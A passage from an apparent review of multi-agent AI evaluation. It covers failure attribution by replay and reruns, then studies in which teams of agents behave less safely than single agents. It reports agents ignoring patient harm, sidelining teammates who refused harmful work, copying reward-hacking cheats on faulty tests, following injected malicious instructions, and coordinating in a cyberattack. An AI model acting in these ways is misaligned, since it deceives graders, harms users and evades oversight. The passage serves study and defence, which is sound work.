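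Luan and colleagues then tested a more targeted repair. Their system detects symptoms such as repeated actions, replays the run to the suspicious step and adds an instruction for dealing with the problem. It repaired 20.2% of the failures in one attempt, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step and 6.9% for up to three complete reruns. This is good evidence that using the symptoms helps with repair. But the random interventions also lacked the specific instruction, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of step contributed.

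Canale and Soulis reduced chance recoveries by selecting failures that agents repeated. Their 62 failures come from a simulated online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. When the researchers replayed the original actions, the agents recovered only 3.5% of the time on average. Thirteen models read the failed runs. For every run, each model chose one step and an action to replace it. The researchers removed free-text explanations from the replacement actions so that a model could not tell the agent how to do the rest of the task.

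The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, although the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, so this shortcut, which works on some labelled benchmarks, did not work here. With only five continuations of each version, the result for any single failure is imprecise, but the average over 62 failures is much more reliable.

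These comparisons also depend on restoring the run correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed list of actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run for nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and including it removed every difference. None of the differences changed the final grade in this test, but an evaluator who compared only the copies would have missed them.

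An incomplete restoration does less harm if the edited and unedited versions both start from the same restored state, because they share the fault. It does more harm if the evaluator compares an edited rerun with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure how closely unedited continuations match the original run before attributing a failure to anything in the run's history. They found no report of such a measurement for any replay method they reviewed.

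### Comparing labels with the chance of success

Reruns can also show where a run went wrong without anyone proposing a correction. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restart an agent many times from different points in a failed run. This gives an estimate of *V*(*hₜ*), the chance that the agent will succeed from the history *hₜ* with its remaining budget. The drop at step *t* is

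$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

and dividing it by the chance at the start gives that step's share of the loss. For the failed calendar patch, the estimates might look like this:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | | |
| Planner leaves out ordinary years | 50% | 30 points | 37.5% |
| Searcher finds the function | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
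| Coder writes the faulty patch | 40% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| Checker accepts it | 0% | 40 points | 50% |

The planner and the checker both get a substantial share of the blame, so the developer does not have to choose between them. Shen and colleagues also replace the idea of unavoidable failure with a measurable one. They call a step the point of no return if, from there on, they can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below 15%.

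They applied the method to 47 failed runs of a bug-fixing agent on SWE-bench Verified, with an average of 331 continuations per run. Four leading models read the same runs and marked the first mistake in each. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's estimated chance of success did not fall. Only seven of their 162 labels matched the largest drop. The two newest models also marked mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator did not clearly do better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps tested.

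The 66% figure probably overstates the problem. Shen and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after most labelled steps from as few as 16 continuations each. If a step lowered that chance from 50% to 40%, estimates from 16 continuations would show no drop about a third of the time. Their measure also depends on the agent's usual behaviour. If the planner left out ordinary years on every run, the chance of success would be low from the start and would not fall when the planner made its mistake. A label on that step could still be correct, and substituting a better plan would show the mistake's effect.

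The labels were still poor guides for deciding when to restart a failing run. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if a controller abandoned such a run and started again with the remaining budget. Restarting at the point chosen from their measurements raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the point a model labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. But few developers could run hundreds of continuations for each failure, so the method is more practical for checking methods that need less computation than for everyday debugging.

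Another way to avoid relying on human judgement is to create failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of successful runs exactly and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps an injection only if it turns success into failure. This check gives better evidence of a cause than a label added afterwards. However, injected errors may not resemble the ones agents make themselves. Also, if the filter relies on a single run, a harmless injection could pass it when the agent happens to fail for another reason.

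The filter is necessary because agents often recover from errors. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) inserted false information into the results of agents that answer questions by searching repeatedly. The agents recovered about 70% of the time from errors at the first or second stage, but only 27% of the time from errors at the third. An obvious mistake in a log may therefore have had no effect on the outcome, especially if it came early.

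### Failures with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes either of two corrections would rescue the run, as with the planner and the checker. A benchmark that accepts only the earliest correction counts the other as wrong, even though it would work. Canale and Soulis avoid this by giving credit for any correction that rescues the run. However, their score measures the ability to find a repair, and that repair may not be at the point where the failure began.

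Other failures contain two errors, each enough to cause the failure alone. Suppose the coder's patch accepts 29 February in every year and also breaks the way the calendar displays dates, and the hidden tests cover both. Correcting only one error still leaves a failing patch, so neither error meets Who&When's definition. Under TraceElephant's definition, the cause is the step at which the first of the two errors became unrecoverable, but a developer who fixed only that error would still have a failing patch. To find both causes, an evaluator has to correct the errors separately and together, as in a factorial test of two components. Five of Canale and Soulis's 62 failures were not repaired by any of the models, perhaps because some of these failures needed more than one correction.

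Errors of omission are hard to assign to a single step. If the agent never tested an ordinary year but could have done so at step 5, 6 or 7, adding the test at any of those steps might have prevented the failure. The earliest-correction rule selects step 5, even if the agent's action there was reasonable. Chen and colleagues would instead look for the component responsible for running the test. EMFA includes specific checks for required actions that the agents left out. For these errors, the benchmark's answer is partly a convention, so a method can score higher by learning the convention without getting better at finding causes.

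A bad handoff may not be the fault of any single subagent. Suppose the searcher reports that the bug is in "the date check", but two functions fit that description and the coder edits the wrong one. The searcher could have named the file, and the coder could have asked which function it meant. Or the searcher may have named the file, but the scaffold removed the name when it shortened the message. In that case no subagent made the mistake, so if a benchmark requires the name of a subagent, no answer is correct.

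Some researchers use a fixed rule to assign blame when more than one component may be at fault. In *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), a builder agent reads a company's documents and writes a customer support agent. A failed support conversation counts as the builder's fault if the support agent lacked any rule it needed, and as the support agent's fault otherwise. This makes the answers consistent, but it can hide the support agent's mistakes when both were at fault. Devanathan and colleagues found that most failures were the support agent's, and the rule cannot explain this because it favours blaming the builder.

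Experts also disagree about ordinary failures. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

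How much annotators agree depends on the question and the instructions they are given. In Luan and colleagues' study, three annotators who practised together and followed shared guidance all chose the same step in 74% of failures. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement of 0.929 on a similar scale for the broader question of whether the agent or a defect in the task was to blame.

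Experts who disagree about which step caused a failure can settle on one label through discussion, but their agreement does not show that the rejected answers were wrong. A method's accuracy against that label is also hard to interpret. If individual experts choose the agreed step in only 75% of runs, a method that scores 75% is doing as well as an individual expert.

In and colleagues instead keep every marked step and rank the steps by how many experts chose each one. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. They concluded that models did poorly on earlier benchmarks largely because those benchmarks required a single answer. That may explain much of the disagreement between models and experts, but not why Shen and colleagues' models so often marked steps that made no measurable difference to the agent's chance of success.

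## Safety behaviour that tests of single agents miss

A coder working alone might test its calendar patch on an ordinary year. In a team, it may leave that test to the checker, which tries only the date in the bug report. An agent can likewise leave the job of preventing harm to another agent that doesn't do it. Tests of single agents would miss both problems, yet companies mostly test the safety of one model at a time. William Anderson pointed out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that the safety documents companies publish with new models contain almost no tests of agents working together.

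### Teams that behave less safely than one agent

The most direct way to check whether safe agents make a safe team is to give the same task to one agent and to a team of agents that use the same model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for consulting and software tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 met the business goals better than a single agent but scored lower on ethics. Human raters who did not know the source of each consulting proposal gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agent's. When some agents in a team refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on.

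With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and on one software task, but it was unchanged on the other software task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues also found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of the gap. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between treating more of the sepsis patients and staying within budget. The other software task involved a news recommender,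 and the articles that attracted the most views were mostly misinformation.

A single agent did each task alone. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table gives the single agent's average lead over the team:

| Model | Lead on sepsis (points) | Lead on news (points) |
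|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. A developer could not have predicted either gap from the model's behaviour alone or from the other gap.

These scores measure a choice between two goals, so a team that missed more sepsis cases usually also spent less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one. This is a value judgement, though it is easy to defend when the task description says that a missed case is fatal.

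### Diffusion of responsibility

Social psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for people's tendency to do less about an emergency when others could also act. To look for this in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of every run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to do each of these things. Some agents that noticed harm ignored it or said that fixing it was another agent's job.

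They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team would remain if runs did not differ in testing, noticing and fixing. The figures are averages over the five models, in points:

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis | Gain left after adjustment | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
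| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

On sepsis, these behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, but the evidence that they caused it is weaker than the figure suggests. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the total gains are causal effects, but the agents chose whether to test or fix anything. A generally more cautious approach, for example, could have led to both the fixes and the better scores. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

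The remedies are a better test of diffusion of responsibility. In one version, one coder was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. In another, every coder had that responsibility and was told to fix safety problems in any part of the program. If the agents only needed a reminder about safety, both versions should have helped. On sepsis, appointing one lead helped most of the models, but making everyone responsible did not reliably help, as diffusion of responsibility predicts.

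But on news, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and a safety lead alone barely helped. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for much of the sepsis gap, but the news gap must have other causes too.

The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety document, in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The document had little effect on testing or fixing in the sepsis task, so it probably made the coders more cautious in their own parts. The combination more than closed the average gap on sepsis and closed about two-thirds of the gap on news. In the consulting tasks, an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent.

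A group chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Critique was unreliable whether it came from separate agents, other coders or the manager, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had seen that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, which may explain the unreliability.

Adding reviewers may also help less than expected when they all use the same model. If each of *k* reviewers misses a problem with probability *q*, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

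$$q^k$$

Three reviewers who each miss 10% of problems will together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same problems. Copies of a model often behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared project the same name.

### How cheating spreads

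In the sepsis teams, nobody may have taken responsibility for a problem. Agents can also learn bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

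When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison alone does not prove that seeing the cheat caused the difference, because the cheats in those records came from real teammates and may have appeared mainly on problems where cheating was easy. Vaid ran further experiments with records prepared in advance. Agents in each condition worked on the same problems, and the records contained the same cheat but differed in one detail, such as its label. Any difference in cheating between conditions must come from that detail or from chance. Vaid also fixed the sample sizes, main outcomes and analyses before each experiment, and the AI readers who confirmed the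 cheats did not know which condition an agent was in.

In one of these experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% did. This is strong evidence that acceptance encourages cheating, but it also shows that most agents would cheat without it. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the test. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

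The controlled experiments also give a smaller effect than the comparison of 94% with 4%. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence and no cheat to copy, 44% of agents working alone cheated. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised this to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6-luna, an increase of about 52 points. Much of what first looked like an effect of being in a team therefore came from that sentence in the instructions.

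Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only the first cheater in each network was assigned at random, so these figures are weaker causal evidence than the label experiments. But cheating was close to zero in large teams with an empty record, so exposure to cheating probably caused much of the spread. Some of the spread may also have come from seeing honest agents fail. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

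Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted. A developer could therefore wait to accept code until it passes hidden tests. The developer could also remove rejected cheats from the shared record, although Vaid did not test this.

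About 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6-luna, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spread between agents, but there an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

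### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The agents in these teams had a common task. In many workplaces, each person's agent will have its own. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with a group in which each user had a separate agent. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. These are Claude Opus 5's results in the first three settings:

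| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as an early meal to fit a medication schedule. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the separate agents.

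The single agent had all the requests and could decide between them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding agents. The causes also differed between settings. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although the larger groups also had different jobs to do. In the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but offered an urgent patient a later appointment because an earlier one would have displaced someone else.

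With group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not reached the model's input before the agent ordered. Paliskara and colleagues changed the scaffold to block an order until the agent had read its messages. With this check, 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded when rerun, compared with 45.5% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, with 47.4% succeeding. But with the computing budget, adding a lead improved results for groups of every size. Developers therefore need to know why a group fails before they choose a remedy.

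### The same model in different scaffolds

Safety can also change when a single model moves to another scaffold, as task scores do. Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested this with 128 simulated office and computing tasks. Each task included an untrusted file or message with a malicious instruction. For example, a user might ask the agent to set up a search index, and the settings file supplied with the task might tell it to store a password in plain text. They ran every case three times in each of 14 pairings of model and scaffold. Four models ran in all three scaffolds, with these rates of successful attack:

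| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often in OpenClaw as in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four models in Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in the other two scaffolds. GLM-5.2 completed over 90% of the users' tasks in every scaffold, so its low attack success rate in Nanobot was probably not just a result of failing to complete tasks. Overall, the model still mattered more than the scaffold. Based on the table's row and column averages, the model accounts for about two-thirds of the variance and the scaffold for just under a fifth.

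The scaffolds differed in their prompts, tools and handling of memory, so Bai and colleagues could not tell which feature protected GLM-5.2. Recognising a threat was not enough to prevent an attack. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 92.2% of runs and attacks succeeded in 54.7%, so both must have happened in at least 46.9% of runs.

Gringras (2026) found much smaller average effects in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Six models answered questions that test for problems such as social bias and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), both directly and through three simple scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third split each question into parts and lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because it left the multiple-choice options out of most of the parts. The drop may therefore be due more to incomplete questions than to less safe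 behaviour by the models.

Scaffolds may have mattered more in *HarnessRisk* because they also determined what a model could do with files, passwords and payments, while those in Gringras's main experiment mostly changed how a model arrived at an answer. Gringras's scaffolds had small effects on average, but the effects varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, the scaffold that split questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

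### How well the simulations represent deployed systems

All four of the main studies put agents in situations designed to cause trouble. Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that no program could meet together, Vaid used tests that no honest program could pass, Paliskara and colleagues gave users too few resources, and every *HarnessRisk* case contained an attack. The results estimate how often agents behave badly in such situations, but not how often the situations occur. A developer needs both:

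$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation})$$

If one task in 10,000 contained an attack like those in *HarnessRisk*, about 55 attacks per million tasks would succeed against GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw and about 13 in Nanobot. If attacks were ten times as common, both numbers would be ten times as high, but the ratio between the two scaffolds would stay the same. The ratio is therefore more likely to hold in practice than either number.

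The simulations are fairly realistic in their use of publicly available scaffolds (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes), although the services these connected to were imitations. They are less realistic in their teams, which usually consisted of copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and developers, which could make their mistakes less alike but could also make coordination harder. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that, in a simple coordination game, collective biases did not change in proportion to the number of agents, so a test with four agents may be a poor guide to a system with hundreds.

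At least some of these behaviours also occur outside experiments designed to produce them. William Anderson describes a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face in which OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels, and some gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue. This resembles the spread of cheating in Vaid's teams. But Anderson notes that agents probably found the others' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident cannot be used to determine how much the messages changed their behaviour.

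Before release, a developer can run the complete system in a sandbox, with the prompts, tools, permissions and number of agents that users will have, and compare it with the same model working alone on the same tasks. If the tasks come from real use, the developer can also measure how often goals conflict when no experimenter has set up the conflict.
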